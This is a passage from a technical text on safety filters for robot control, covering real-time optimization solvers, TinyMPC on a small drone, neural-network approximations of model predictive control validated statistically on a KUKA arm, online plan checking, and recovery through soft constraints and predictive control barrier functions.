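Here $\tilde\pi$ is the filtered policy, $\gamma$ is the discount factor per time step, and $\delta$ is the largest divergence between the two policies in any state. $A$ is the largest amount by which a single action can be better or worse than the policy's average. The bound is very loose, because with $\gamma = 0.99$ the factor in front of $A\sqrt\delta$ is about 14,000. It is also in tension with the derivation of the filter, because a deterministic filter has an infinite divergence from any smooth distribution, and the bound then guarantees nothing.

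### From a nonlinear plan to a quadratic program

The parking filter took an average of 80 ms per step on a desktop computer, and its time step was 100 ms. A quadrotor's motors may need a command every 2 ms. The Crazyflie filter above avoided this problem by using a two-state model to correct only a slow position target. A filter that accounts for the limits of individual motors needs all 12 state variables and must run at the full rate.

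A common method for nonlinear planning problems is *sequential quadratic programming*. Collect all planned states and inputs in a vector $z$. Write the objective as $\phi(z)$, the model as $h(z)=0$ and the limits as $g(z)\le 0$. The solver starts from a guess and looks for the best change $\Delta$ by solving

$$
\begin{aligned}
\min_{\Delta}\quad & \tfrac12\,\Delta^\top H\Delta + \nabla\phi(z)^\top\Delta \\
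\text{subject to}\quad & h(z) + J_h(z)\,\Delta = 0,\\
& g(z) + J_g(z)\,\Delta \le 0 ,
\end{aligned}
$$

where $J_h$ and $J_g$ contain the derivatives of $h$ and $g$, and $H$ approximates the curvature of the problem. This is a quadratic program. The solver adds $\Delta$ to $z$, linearizes again and repeats until the changes are negligible.

Real-time controllers rarely run the optimization until it converges. In the *real-time iteration*, the computer solves one quadratic program per time step, applies the first input and starts the next step from the resulting plan. This works well when the state changes little between steps. But the plan satisfies only the linearized model and limits, so a safety proof that assumes an exact solution doesn't apply to it.

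Solvers can also save time with a *warm start*, which means starting from the previous solution. The shifted plan from the proof of recursive feasibility is a natural starting point. Dinh (2025), in *Real-Time QP Solvers*, tested 14 solvers on problems from legged robots and found that much of the benefit reported for warm starts comes from keeping the solver's data in memory between problems. This made one solver 24.8 times faster, while the warm start itself made it only 1.22 times faster. A filter may benefit even less from a warm start if its controller's proposals jump from step to step.

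Three common families of solver differ in how they handle the inequalities. *Active-set* solvers start with a guess of which limits the solution will touch, treat those limits as equations and solve the resulting linear system. They then add or remove one limit at a time and solve again until the solution is correct. They are fast on small problems, but the number of iterations can rise sharply when many limits become active at once.

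*Interior-point* solvers replace the limits with a term that grows without bound near them, and gradually weaken this term as they approach the solution. They usually need fewer than 50 iterations and reach high accuracy, but each iteration takes a lot of computation and they benefit less from a warm start.

*Operator-splitting* solvers keep two copies of the plan, one that follows the model but may exceed the limits and one that stays within the limits but may not follow the model. Each iteration recomputes the first copy, clips the second to the limits and updates a multiplier that penalizes the difference between them. The usual version is the *alternating direction method of multipliers* (ADMM). Each iteration takes little computation, but high accuracy takes many iterations. Suppose the proposed input is 3 and the limit is 1, so the correct answer is 1. Starting from zero with a penalty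 weight of 1, the first copy takes the values 1.5, 1.75, 1.38, 1.19 and 1.09, so it is further from the answer after two iterations than after one.

A solver's default settings can matter as much as the choice of solver family. One solver in Dinh's tests took 4.56 s with its defaults and 20 ms with the settings it provides for predictive control. Another reported that a solvable problem had no solution, which in a safety filter would trigger an unnecessary emergency response.

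### Why the work can grow with the horizon and not its cube

A drone model with 12 states and 4 inputs has 16 unknowns per time step, or 160 for a horizon of $N=10$. Solving a general linear system with 160 unknowns takes on the order of $160^3$, or about 4.1 million, elementary operations. But each planned state depends directly only on the state and input one step earlier, so the solver can use a Riccati recursion, which eliminates one time step at a time, working backwards from the end of the horizon. Each elimination involves a block of 16 unknowns, so the total is on the order of $10 \times 16^3$, or about 41,000, operations. Both figures leave out constant factors. Doubling the horizon doubles the operation count for the recursion and multiplies the count for the general method by eight.

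The alternative is to *condense* the problem by expressing every planned state through the inputs. This leaves 40 unknowns for the drone, and $40^3$ is 64,000, which is competitive at this horizon, but the advantage disappears at longer horizons. Dinh timed both forms on a model of a four-legged robot with 13 states and 12 inputs, and the table gives the fastest solver's time for each.

| Horizon $N$ | Time structure kept | Condensed |
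|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.71 ms | 0.41 ms |
| 20 | 1.66 ms | 2.67 ms |
| 30 | 2.66 ms | 7.51 ms |
| 40 | 3.44 ms | 15.5 ms |

### TinyMPC on a 27-gram drone

These times come from a laptop-class processor, but the Crazyflie has a 168 MHz microcontroller with 192 kB of working memory. For such microcontrollers, *TinyMPC* (Alavilli, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) presents an ADMM solver that does the most demanding calculations offline.

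Updating the copy that follows the model means minimizing a quadratic cost with linear dynamics and no limits, which a Riccati recursion solves. Its feedback gain normally varies along the horizon, but over a long horizon it settles to a constant $K$, and the matrix $P$ that describes the remaining cost settles too. TinyMPC computes both in advance and stores them with

$$
C_1 = (R + B^\top P B)^{-1}, \qquad C_2 = (A - BK)^\top ,
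$$

where $R$ contains the weights on the inputs, including the ADMM penalty. During flight, only the linear terms change. Working backwards from the end of the plan, the solver computes

$$
d_k = C_1\,(B^\top p_{k+1} + r_k), \qquad
p_k = q_k + C_2\,p_{k+1} - K^\top r_k ,
$$

where $q_k$ and $r_k$ are the current linear costs of the state and the input. It then runs forwards with $u_k = -Kx_k - d_k$ to obtain the new plan. The solver never has to invert or factorize a matrix in flight. For the drone with $N=10$, one iteration takes about 5,000 multiplications for these two passes.

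On a faster microcontroller with 512 kB of memory, TinyMPC was up to 8.85 times as fast per iteration as OSQP, a widely used ADMM solver. With four inputs and $N=10$, OSQP ran out of memory at 16 states, while TinyMPC needed about 400 kB for 32 states. OSQP didn't fit on the Crazyflie.

In flight, TinyMPC ran at 500 Hz with $N=15$. It followed a fast figure of eight at up to 1.5 m/s, while the drone crashed almost immediately with two of its standard controllers. When the drone started with a tilt of 90°, TinyMPC recovered within 23 cm and stayed within the motor limits. Two other controllers recovered with errors of 40 and 65 cm but commanded more thrust than the motors could deliver.

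Avoiding a moving stick was harder because limits that switch on and off require many more iterations. Alavilli and colleagues lowered the rate to 100 Hz for this test and planned 20 steps ahead. They also required the drone to stay in a vertical plane, but it strayed by up to about 5 cm.

TinyMPC is a controller, not a safety filter. Changing its cost function would not be enough to make it one, because its stored matrices are valid only if the weights are the same at every step, and a one-step filter puts weight only on the first input. The flights also had no terminal set. They show that the chip can handle a problem of this size, but not that a filter running on it would keep its guarantee.

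Wikner, Arnström and Axehill (2026), in *On Real-Time Feasibility of High-Rate MPC...*, ran the active-set solver DAQP, an alternative to ADMM, on the same microcontroller at 500 Hz, also with 12 states and $N=15$. DAQP was faster than TinyMPC in their tests. Their problem had limits only on the inputs, whereas a safety filter also needs limits on the states.

### A deadline needs a worst case

Average solve times don't show whether a solver will always meet its deadline. At 500 Hz, a solver that meets its deadline 99% of the time still misses it five times per second. Reducing the average time can also make the worst case slower. *Robust and Efficient Embedded Convex Optimization through First-Order Adaptive Caching* (2025) adapts TinyMPC's stored matrices during operation. On 100 random systems of the drone's size, this cut the average time from 23.5 to 12.5 ms, but the slowest solution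 took 12.5% longer.

The published times for TinyMPC also disagree. Alavilli and colleagues report that it converged within seven iterations and 2 ms at every step of the figure of eight. In *AccelMPC*, Grillo and Plancher (2026) measured 52.3 µs per iteration for each step of the horizon. At that rate, seven iterations with $N=15$ would take 5.5 ms. They timed the solver inside the drone's complete flight software, so other tasks competing for the processor may explain part of the difference.

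Most solvers let the user cap the number of iterations, which guarantees an answer on time but not a good one. Wu, Xiao and Braatz (2025), in *EIQP*, call this "cheating", because the solver may stop at a different accuracy each time. For a safety filter, an inaccurate answer can mean a backup plan that violates a limit. Their own interior-point solver always performs exactly

$$
\left\lceil \frac{\log\big((n+1)/\epsilon\big)}{-\log\big(1 - 0.4142/\sqrt{n+1}\big)} \right\rceil
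$$

iterations, where $n$ is the number of inequality constraints and $\epsilon$ the required accuracy. With 99 constraints and an accuracy of $10^{-6}$, this gives 436 iterations. The number depends only on the size of the problem, so it still holds when the real-time iteration changes the matrices at every step. Within the same number of iterations, the solver also detects whether the problem has no solution.

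The certificate makes the solver slower. In an aircraft example with a time step of 50 ms, the solver took 8.7 ms for $N=10$, 47.6 ms for $N=20$ and 86.3 ms for $N=25$ on a desktop computer. From $N=15$ on, the aircraft also violated its limits slightly, because the larger problems are more numerically sensitive and would need a smaller $\epsilon$.

*A Time-certified Predictor-corrector IPM Algorithm for Box-QP* (Wu, Che and colleagues, 2025) makes an earlier certified solver five times as fast, but the solver accepts only an upper and a lower limit on each variable. To use it for nonlinear systems with state limits, Wu, Che and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Certified and Efficient NMPC via Koopman Operator*, learn a linear model with many extra variables and move its equations into the objective as a penalty. This guarantees that the problem has a solution, but the guarantee is not worth it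 for a safety filter, because a plan that may deviate from its own model is weak evidence that the real system can follow it.

For active-set solvers, a designer can find the worst case by analysing the problem offline. In theory, the number of iterations can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, but in practice it is usually far smaller. *A Unifying Complexity Certification Framework for Active-Set Methods for Convex Quadratic Programming* (Arnström and Axehill, 2020) divides the set of possible states into regions in which the solver goes through the same sequence of guesses. *Exact Worst-Case Execution-Time Analysis for Implicit Model Predictive Control* (Arnström, Broman and Axehill, 2023) then runs one problem from each region on the actual processor. The longest time measured is the exact worst case, provided the processor always starts from a known condition and no other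 task interrupts the solver.

Wikner and colleagues applied this analysis to the Crazyflie. They relaxed these two conditions because the drone runs a real-time operating system. They didn't account for the chip's limited numerical precision. They also reduced the number of regions by certifying only a rotated box around the states recorded in a test flight, with an optional margin.

That shortcut is risky for a safety filter. The filter's solution depends on the proposed input as well as the state, so the analysis has to cover 16 variables instead of 12. An untrained controller may also take the drone to states that no test flight has visited. A certificate would therefore have to cover every state in which the filter may operate and every input the controller can propose. Without one, the designer needs either a fallback for when solutions arrive late, such as a stored plan, or a way to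 replace the solver with something that has a fixed computing time, such as a neural network.

### Special chips and graphics processors

Grillo and Plancher removed the bottleneck by equipping a 35 g Crazyflie with a 6 g board carrying a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits can be configured for a particular calculation. The solver uses ADMM with precomputed matrices and whole-number arithmetic, so in flight the chip only adds, multiplies, shifts and compares numbers. At $N=10$ it completes 22 to 24 iterations within 1 ms, while TinyMPC on the microcontroller completes two.

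In one test, the drone received a star-shaped path whose points lay outside a permitted square, and it stayed inside the square while the controller issued 1,000 commands per second. In another, it dodged boxes that two people carried through its path. The controller treated each box as a flat boundary with a fixed direction. Only the boundary's position changed, so the stored matrices remained valid. The chip always performs the same number of iterations, so the computing time is fixed but the accuracy can vary. Grillo and Plancher leave guarantees on accuracy and constraint satisfaction to future work.

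Other recent solvers extend what small processors can handle or move the work to graphics processors. *TinySDP* (2026) adds semidefinite constraints to the cached approach, which can represent some nonconvex limits such as obstacles. In *Parallel-in-Time Nonlinear Optimal Control via GPU-native Sequential Convex Programming* (2026), Zou, Zhang and colleagues planned quadrotor flights around obstacles on an embedded graphics processor. Their method was 4.1 times as fast as a parallel method on an ordinary processor and used 51% less energy. *CUDA MPC* (2026) processes the steps of the horizon in parallel but has not yet been tested on embedded hardware. In simulations of a quadrotor and a humanoid, *FAME-QP* (2026) had shorter delays than other graphics-processor solvers.

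A graphics processor helps little with a single small problem. Dinh found that for a problem with 30 unknowns, sending the data to the device and back took longer than solving the problem on one core of an ordinary processor. The device matched that core only when it solved tens of problems at once. *GATO* (Du, Adabag and colleagues, 2025) presents a solver designed for such batches, with measured speeds 18 to 21 times those of ordinary processors.

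A drone in flight solves only one filter problem at a time, but a learning agent may train in hundreds of simulations at once. *TurboMPC* (2026) is a solver for this kind of parallel training, and it also computes the derivatives that training requires. Batching could speed up training with a filter, which made each step take about five times as long in the earlier drone experiments.

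## A robot arm: replacing the optimization with a neural network

The solvers for small quadrotors compute a new plan at every time step. A designer can instead solve the problem in advance for many states and store the answers in a form that the computer can evaluate quickly and in a fixed amount of time. The stored answer can be exact for small linear systems, but for a robot arm it has to be an approximation, usually a neural network, and the designer needs a reason to trust it.

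### Storing the exact solution

In *The explicit linear quadratic regulator for constrained systems* (2002), Bemporad, Morari and colleagues solved the MPC problem for linear systems offline, with the current state as a parameter, an approach now called *explicit MPC*. If the model and the limits are linear and the cost is quadratic, the best input is a continuous, piecewise linear function of the state. Each piece covers a region of states where the best plan touches the same combination of limits. Within a region, the touched limits become equations, and their solution changes linearly with the state. *Approximate Dynamic Programming for Constrained Linear Systems* (2022) describes the usual implementation, in which the controller stores the boundaries and formula of every region, finds the region containing the current state and applies its formula.

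Take the system $x^+ = x + u$, with the state limited to ±1 and the input to ±0.5. A controller that brings the next state as close to zero as possible has three regions: it applies $-x$ if the state is within ±0.5, and full input in one direction or the other if it isn't. A safety filter for the same system has five regions and the formula

$$
u = \min\big\{\max\{u_{\text{prop}},\, -0.5,\, -1-x\},\; 0.5,\; 1-x\big\},
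$$

in which each of the five terms is the answer in one region.

For larger problems, there are too many regions to store. With four inputs and a horizon of 10 steps, each of the 40 planned values can be at its lower limit, at its upper limit or in between. This gives $3^{40}$, or about $10^{19}$, combinations before counting any limits on the state. Most never occur, but the number that do still grows too fast. With nonlinear dynamics, the pieces are also no longer linear.

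### Designing the controller to tolerate errors

A neural network can learn a nonlinear MPC law from examples, but never exactly. Small errors matter because optimal plans often run right along a limit. Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, therefore allow for the error before they train the network. They choose a tolerance $\eta$ and design a robust MPC controller that stays safe even if every input it requests is wrong by up to $\eta$. The limits shrink along the plan according to the same formula as in the swing-up pendulum's filter, and the margin for one step is proportional to $\eta$. The network then has to satisfy

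$$
\lVert \pi_{\text{net}}(x) - \pi_{\text{MPC}}(x) \rVert_\infty \le \eta
$$

at every state the system visits. If it does, its command equals the MPC command plus a disturbance that the design already covers, and the proofs of safety and stability carry over to the network.

Hertneck and colleagues' example is a simulated chemical reactor with two state variables, controlled by the flow of coolant. The tolerance for the network's error was 0.0051, about a quarter of a percent of the range of the flow. The published parameters imply that even this tolerance shrinks the limits by about 27% at the end of the 18 s plan. An older way of calculating the margins would have allowed an error of at most $10^{-41}$, which no network could achieve. They solved the MPC problem at 1.6 million states and trained a small network with about 100 neurons on the solutions. The network took 3 ms to evaluate,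 compared with 0.71 s for the optimization.

### Counting sampled trajectories

Nobody can check the inequality at every state, so Hertneck and colleagues test it on simulated trajectories from random starting states. A trajectory passes if the network's error stays within $\eta$ at every step until the system reaches the terminal set. They count whole trajectories rather than single states because successive states on the same trajectory are not independent.

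Let $\tilde\mu$ be the share of $p$ sampled trajectories that pass and $\mu$ the true probability of passing. Hoeffding's inequality, in the one-sided form that *Event-triggered Learning for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) also uses, limits how far the sample can flatter the network:

$$
\Pr\big(\tilde\mu - \mu \ge \varepsilon\big) \le e^{-2p\varepsilon^2}.
$$

To be 99% confident that the true failure rate exceeds the observed one by less than 0.01, set both the right-hand side and $\varepsilon$ to 0.01. This gives

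$$
p = \frac{\ln 100}{2 \times 0.01^2} \approx 23{,}000
$$

independent trajectories. Halving $\varepsilon$ quadruples the number. Hertneck and colleagues used the two-sided form, which needs about 26,500. They stopped at 34,980 trajectories, of which 99.87% passed, and concluded with 99% confidence that the controller is stable and safe from at least 99% of random starting states.

Hoeffding's inequality requires more trajectories than necessary when failures are rare, because it has to hold for every possible failure rate. If no trajectory fails, 459 are enough to show with 99% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. The stated confidence is also slightly too high, because the inequality assumes that the number of trajectories is fixed in advance, while the procedure adds trajectories until the network passes.

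Validation takes a lot of computation because it solves the original MPC problem at every step of every trajectory for comparison. The reactor example took about 500 hours on a four-core computer, including generating the training data. As with the disturbance samples in the 2018 scheme, the result holds only if the real starting states come from the same distribution as the sampled ones.

### The KUKA arm

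*Safe and Fast Tracking on a Robot Manipulator* (Nubert, Köhler and colleagues, 2019) applied the method used on the reactor to a real robot arm, a KUKA LBR4+ with seven joints. The tip of the arm had to follow a target that a person moved, without hitting a box or the rest of the robot. The target could jump, or lie somewhere the arm couldn't safely reach.

The position of the tip depends on only four of the joints, so the model has eight state variables (four angles and four speeds) and four inputs (the joint accelerations). Lower-level controllers turn the accelerations into motor torques. Each joint may move at up to 2.3 rad/s and accelerate at up to 8 rad/s². The optimization uses smooth surfaces that enclose the obstacles with some margin instead of their exact shapes.

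The robust MPC controller has no terminal set prepared in advance. It chooses a resting pose together with each plan and requires the plan to end in a region around that pose. The optimization also chooses the size of this region, $\alpha$, which has to satisfy

$$
\frac{\bar w}{1-\rho} \;\le\; \alpha \;\le\; \text{the distance from the resting pose to the nearest limit},
$$

where $\bar w$ bounds the disturbance in one step and $\rho$ is the factor by which feedback shrinks a deviation per step. The left side is the width that the tube eventually reaches, so the arm can stay in the region indefinitely. The cost draws the resting pose towards the target. If the target is inside the box, the arm settles at a safe pose outside it.

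Nubert and colleagues compared predicted with measured motion to find $\bar w$. The largest difference was 0.06, and they used 0.1 in the design. In thousands of runs with the optimization, the arm never came close to an obstacle. But it was slow to react to a new target, taking between 400 and 800 ms, because the controller computed a new plan every 400 ms and applied it in the following interval.

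The network was meant to replace a version of this controller that uses 40 ms steps. To make learning easier, Nubert and colleagues dropped the box and kept only the constraint that stops the robot from hitting itself. The network's 11 inputs are the eight state variables and the three coordinates of the target. It has 20 hidden layers and about five million parameters, and was trained on about 50 million solved problems.

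They also refined the test for the network. Errors in the robot model and errors of the network both push the arm off its planned path, so the two have to share one disturbance budget:

$$
\bar w = \bar w_{\text{model}} + \bar w_{\text{net}} .
$$

The network passes at a state if the next state predicted under its command is within $\bar w_{\text{net}}$ of the one predicted under the MPC command. Comparing the next states is less strict than comparing the commands, because some errors in the command hardly change the next state.

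Even so, the network passed at only about 90% of the sampled points, and a trajectory has to pass at all its points. If the steps were independent, a one-second motion of 25 steps would pass only 7% of the time. Real steps aren't independent, but Nubert and colleagues acknowledge that the result is too weak for a high-probability guarantee on whole trajectories.

On the real arm, evaluating the network took 1 ms, about 200 times faster than the optimization. The arm reacted within 40 ms and followed a moving target more closely. Nubert and colleagues saw no failures in the experiments they report, although the commands sometimes exceeded the acceleration limit, mainly because the inner feedback loop amplified measurement noise. The evidence for the network's safety is therefore experimental and limited to an arm with no obstacle in its way.

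### Checking every plan before using it

A network that fails at one point in ten can still be useful if the computer notices when it fails. Hose, Köhler and colleagues (2023), in *Approximate non-linear model predictive control with safety-augmented neural networks*, train the network to output the whole plan instead of only its first input. Finding a plan is hard, but checking one takes only a simulation. At each time step, their algorithm works as follows:

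1. The network outputs a plan of $N$ inputs for the current state.
2. The computer simulates this plan with the model and checks every limit and the terminal condition.
3. If the plan passes and costs no more than the rest of the previous plan, the computer adopts it. Otherwise it continues the previous plan.
4. The computer applies the first input, removes it from the plan and appends one input from the terminal set's own controller.

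The proof is the usual one for recursive feasibility, which needs a valid plan at each step but not an optimal one. The cost comparison is needed only to make the system converge to its target, so a safety filter could leave it out and accept any valid plan whose first input is close to the proposed one.

Suppose the cart from the first example is at 8.17 m and moving at 2.67 m/s, and its stored plan is to brake at full strength and stop exactly at the wall. If the network's plan started with −1.9 m/s² instead of −2 and then braked at full strength, the cart would stop 5 cm inside the wall. The simulation shows this, so the cart follows the stored plan.

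Hose and colleagues tested the algorithm in simulation on a similar reactor and on a quadcopter with ten state variables that had to fly to a point 14.5 cm from a wall.

| | Reactor | Quadcopter |
|---|---|---|
| New states for which the network's plan was valid | 99% | 72% |
| Safe runs, network alone | 99.9% | 84.8% |
| Safe runs, with the check | 100% | 100% |
| Steps that continued the previous plan | 48.8% | 8.2% |
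| Computing time per step | 0.08 ms | 0.21 ms |

In one run, the quadcopter's network produced valid plans for the first 0.6 s. The quadcopter flew into the wall 0.3 s later without the check, but avoided it with the check by following the previous plan for three steps. The reactor continued its previous plan in nearly half of all steps, almost always because that plan had a lower objective value and not because the network's plan was unsafe.

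Solving the optimization online took about four orders of magnitude longer, partly because the solver had no warm start. Even a single solver iteration took 2.4 ms for the quadcopter, about ten times as long as the network and the check together, and its result may violate the limits.

Validation with Hoeffding's inequality shows that the network is safe from, say, 99% of starting states, but it does not reveal during operation whether the current run started from one of the other 1%. The online check examines the actual plan at the actual state. With this check, a poor network makes the system less efficient but not less safe, and the designer can retrain it without validating it again. However, the check needs a valid plan at the start and an exact model, because a disturbance such as a gust of wind could invalidate both the new plan and the stored one. The tolerance in the design for the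 KUKA arm also covered errors in the robot model, whereas Hose and colleagues leave such errors to future work.

### Why a filter is harder to approximate

The networks described so far imitate controllers, whose output depends on the state and perhaps a target. A safety filter's output also depends on the proposed input. For the quadcopter, Hose and colleagues used 9.6 million solved problems, equivalent to a grid with about five values for each of the ten state variables. A filter for the quadcopter would add three variables for the proposed input. At the same density, it would need 125 times as many problems, and generating the data would take more than 500,000 processor-core hours instead of 4,100.

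For the KUKA arm, a filter would take 12 inputs instead of 11, because four proposed accelerations would replace the three target coordinates. But the training data would have to cover anything an untrained agent might propose at any step, whereas a person moves the target fairly predictably.

This also undermines statistical validation. The sampled trajectories depend on the agent that proposes the commands, so the calculated failure rate applies only to that agent. As the agent learns, the distribution of trajectories changes, and the agent may come to favour commands that the network wrongly accepts. A predictive filter that solves its optimization is safe with any controller. For a network to be safe with any controller too, its error would have to stay within the tolerance for every combination of state and proposal, and Hose and colleagues note that such uniform bounds are hard to achieve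 for large systems. An online check avoids this difficulty because the validity of a plan doesn't depend on which controller proposed its first input.

Some designs give the network only the state, for example by training it on a predictive control barrier function or using it as a backup controller. Schoellig and colleagues describe *model predictive shielding* as a simulation-based variant of the predictive filter. It calculates the state that the proposed input would lead to and simulates a fixed backup controller from there. If the simulated system stays safe, the filter accepts the input. A network used as the backup controller doesn't take the proposed input as an argument, but the filter can only accept or reject that input and can't search for the nearest safe one.

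*FAITH* (2026) keeps the extra argument. One network estimates whether an action is safe in a given state, and another outputs a correction to the proposed action. The second network initially makes almost no correction. It trains on a mixture of recorded and random actions, with a growing penalty for unsafe results. In theory, when no action meets the safety condition, a large enough penalty brings the corrected action close to the safest one available. This result assumes a perfect minimizer, so it holds for the trained network only up to its learning errors.

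### Precomputing the safe inputs

With a single input, the safe commands at a given state often form an interval, and the filter only has to clip the proposal to that interval. In the five-region example above, the interval runs from the larger of $-0.5$ and $-1-x$ to the smaller of $0.5$ and $1-x$. Both ends depend only on the state, so the computer can store them without a separate entry for each proposal.

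In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Ideas from Model Predictive Control*, Schäfer, Rehrl and colleagues (2026) precompute the safe inputs for a nonlinear laboratory machine with one degree of freedom. They use MPC offline to find the *feasible state-action space*, the set of state and input combinations that still allow the machine to satisfy its constraints. This set excludes states that already violate a limit and states from which a violation can no longer be avoided. While the agent trains and operates, the filter projects each proposed action onto this set without solving a planning problem. The agent explored the physical machine successfully and settled on a stable policy.

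The approach gives up the implicit safe set, which Wabersich and Zeilinger regarded as an advantage of their method in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018). This trade-off is reasonable for one joint, where a grid with 100 values each for angle, speed and torque has a million points. At the same resolution, the KUKA model, with eight state variables and four inputs, would need $10^{24}$ points. A grid also needs a margin to account for the gaps between its points.

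### Approximations for larger systems

In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) avoid the grid by learning a backup policy. They train this policy to make its control invariant set as large as possible. The set stays implicit, as in a predictive filter. They then train the agent through a projection layer at its output that enforces the resulting safety condition, instead of correcting its commands afterwards. They tested the method on systems with up to ten state variables, where earlier provably safe methods struggle. The theory assumes a known model without disturbances.

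A network can also replace only one part of the planning problem. In *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026), the MPC controller still optimizes online but uses a learned safe set. The paper arranges safe sets in a hierarchy of classes, with control invariant sets innermost. The outer classes also include sets that are not control invariant, much as the 2018 scheme accepted terminal sets that were safe but not invariant.

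Another approach approximates only the controller and keeps the safety filter online. *Safe Imitation Learning of Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2022) does this for flexible robot arms, whose bending adds so many state variables that nonlinear MPC is often too slow. *MPC-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning and Lipschitz-Based Filtering for Structured Nonlinear Systems* (2025) uses MPC offline to guide the learning agent and only a lightweight filter during operation.

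Many learned controllers still have no certificate. *Coupled State-Space Modelling, Control, and Policy Distillation for Hybrid Rigid-Pneumatic Manipulators* (2026) describes an arm for which MPC gave the best tracking and safety but was too slow to run in real time. A neural network imitates the MPC after training with DAgger, the algorithm also used to train the miniature race car's network. The network's output range keeps every actuator within its limits, but nothing prevents collisions, and the experiments only count them.

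## A vehicle outside its safe set: infeasibility, solver failure and backup plans

A gust stronger than the designer allowed for can push a vehicle to a state from which no backup plan exists. The optimization then has no solution, so the filter has no input to send. A slow solver or a wrong model can also leave the filter without a usable plan, but each cause needs a different remedy.

### Telling the failures apart

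Infeasibility doesn't always mean that a violation is unavoidable. In the example of the cart and the wall at 10 m, suppose the filter has a horizon of four steps. If a push leaves the cart at 9 m and 3 m/s, the optimization has no solution, and the cart will hit the wall because it needs 2.25 m to stop. If a push leaves it at 0 m and 5 m/s, it can stop 3.75 m short of the wall, but the optimization still has no solution because stopping takes five steps. Full braking is the sensible input in both cases, but the basic filter doesn't supply it.

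A solver can also fail when a solution exists, by running out of time or by wrongly reporting that the problem is infeasible. To help identify this case, the computer shifts the previous plan by one step, simulates it from the measured state and checks the limits. If the plan passes, a solution exists and the solver has failed.

A wrong model does not make the optimization infeasible right away. Suppose the cart's brakes have worn from 2 to 1.5 m/s². At 7 m and 2 m/s, the filter still allows an acceleration of 1.33 m/s² and plans to stop exactly at the wall. The cart reaches 8.17 m as predicted, and the filter commands full braking, but the cart slows at only 1.5 m/s². Half a second later it is at 9.31 m, still moving at 1.92 m/s, and the optimization has no solution for the first time. Even if the cart keeps braking, it will not stop until 10.54 m, past the wall.

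### Soft constraints and exact penalties

Many practical filters, including the one for the miniature race car, use soft constraints so that the optimization always has a solution. If the state limits are $c(x) \le 0$, a *slack variable* $\xi_i \ge 0$ relaxes them to $c(x_i) \le \xi_i$ at step $i$ of the plan, and the objective penalizes the slack. The input limits stay hard because the actuators cannot exceed them. CBF filters do the same. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) uses slack to relax the learned barrier conditions and proves that no amount of slack enlarges the set of admissible inputs.

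The form of the penalty matters. Suppose the proposed input is 3 and a state limit allows at most 1. With a penalty proportional to the violation, the filter minimizes

$$
|3-u| + \rho\,\max(0,\,u-1).
$$

For any weight $\rho$ above 1, the answer is 1, as with a hard limit. With $\rho$ below 1, the filter passes the 3 unchanged. Such a penalty is called *exact* because, with a large enough weight, the soft problem gives the hard problem's solution whenever one exists. If the penalty is instead proportional to the square of the violation, the answer for all but the smallest weights is $1 + 1/(2\rho)$, which exceeds the limit however large the weight is.

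Exactness applies only to states from which the hard problem has a solution. From other states, the filter trades off the penalty against staying close to the proposed input. In *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems*, Didier and Zeilinger (2024) simulated a pendulum that started at 5 rad/s, above its limit of 1.5 rad/s. The soft-constrained filter brought the pendulum back within its limits with a large penalty but not with a small one.

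### Why softening alone may not bring the system back

The designer can remove this competition by solving two problems. The first finds the smallest total slack, and the second finds the input closest to the proposal among plans that need no more slack than that. Wabersich and Zeilinger point out that even this separation doesn't guarantee recovery.

For example, suppose a robot moves along a line by at most 1 m per step. It must not enter a strip between 0 and 1.5 m, and the terminal set begins at 2 m. A push has left the robot at 0 m, on the wrong side of the strip. To cross, it must stop once inside the strip, at 1 m, which is 0.5 m from the nearer edge and so requires a slack of 0.5. With a horizon of four steps, the plan can place this stop at the first, second or third step with the same total slack. If the solver picks the third and the controller proposes standing still, the filter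 allows it. The situation is the same at the next step, so the robot may plan to cross forever without doing so.

A second problem arises when the terminal set is too far away to reach within the horizon. The last planned state then needs slack too, and there may be no input that reduces that slack.

### The predictive control barrier function

Wabersich and Zeilinger solve both problems with two changes to the slack problem. They tighten the state limits a little more at each step of the plan, and they measure the final state with a control barrier function. Their slack problem is

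$$
\begin{aligned}
h_{\text{PB}}(x) = \min_{u_i,\,\xi_i} \quad & \alpha_f\,\xi_N + \sum_{i=0}^{N-1} \lVert \xi_i \rVert \\
\text{subject to} \quad & x_0 = x, \quad x_{i+1} = f(x_i,u_i), \quad u_i \in \mathbb{U}, \\
& c(x_i) \le -\Delta_i + \xi_i, \quad \xi_i \ge 0, \quad i = 0,\dots,N-1,\\
& h_f(x_N) \le \xi_N, \quad \xi_N \ge 0 .
\end{aligned}
$$

The margins $\Delta_i$ start at zero and increase with $i$, so postponing a violation increases the penalty. With $\Delta_i = 0.01\,i$, the penalty is 0.51 if the robot crosses the strip now and 0.53 if it waits one step, so it has to cross now.

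The function $h_f$ is a discrete-time CBF with the opposite sign to the pendulum's CBF, so it is at most zero on the safe set and positive outside. At every state in a larger domain, some admissible input must also lower $h_f$ by a positive amount, until the state reaches the terminal set.

The proof that $h_{\text{PB}}$ decreases starts from the usual shifted plan, which drops the first input of the best plan and appends an input that lowers $h_f$. Each remaining slack moves one step earlier, where the limit is looser by $\Delta_{i+1}-\Delta_i$, so the slack shrinks by that amount or to zero. The terminal slack shrinks too. New slack can appear only at the old final state, which must now also meet the ordinary state limits. If that state violates them, it must lie well outside the terminal set, where $h_f$ can fall by at least some $\varepsilon_f > 0$. If $\hat c$ is the largest possible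 violation in the domain of $h_f$, a weight $\alpha_f \ge \hat c/\varepsilon_f$ ensures that the terminal cost falls by at least as much as the new slack adds.

The value $h_{\text{PB}}$ is therefore itself a CBF, which Wabersich and Zeilinger call a *predictive control barrier function*. Its safe set contains all states with $h_{\text{PB}}(x)=0$, from which a plan without slack exists. The theorem states that this set is asymptotically stable within the domain

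$$
\{x : h_{\text{PB}}(x) \le \alpha_f\gamma_f\},
$$

where $\gamma_f$ is a level of $h_f$ up to which the terminal function is valid. A system that starts near the safe set stays near it, and a system that starts anywhere in the domain converges to it. A larger $\alpha_f$ allows recovery from larger violations, until the problem becomes numerically difficult.

At each time step, the algorithm works as follows:

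1. It measures the state.
2. It obtains the proposed input and, in parallel, solves the slack problem.
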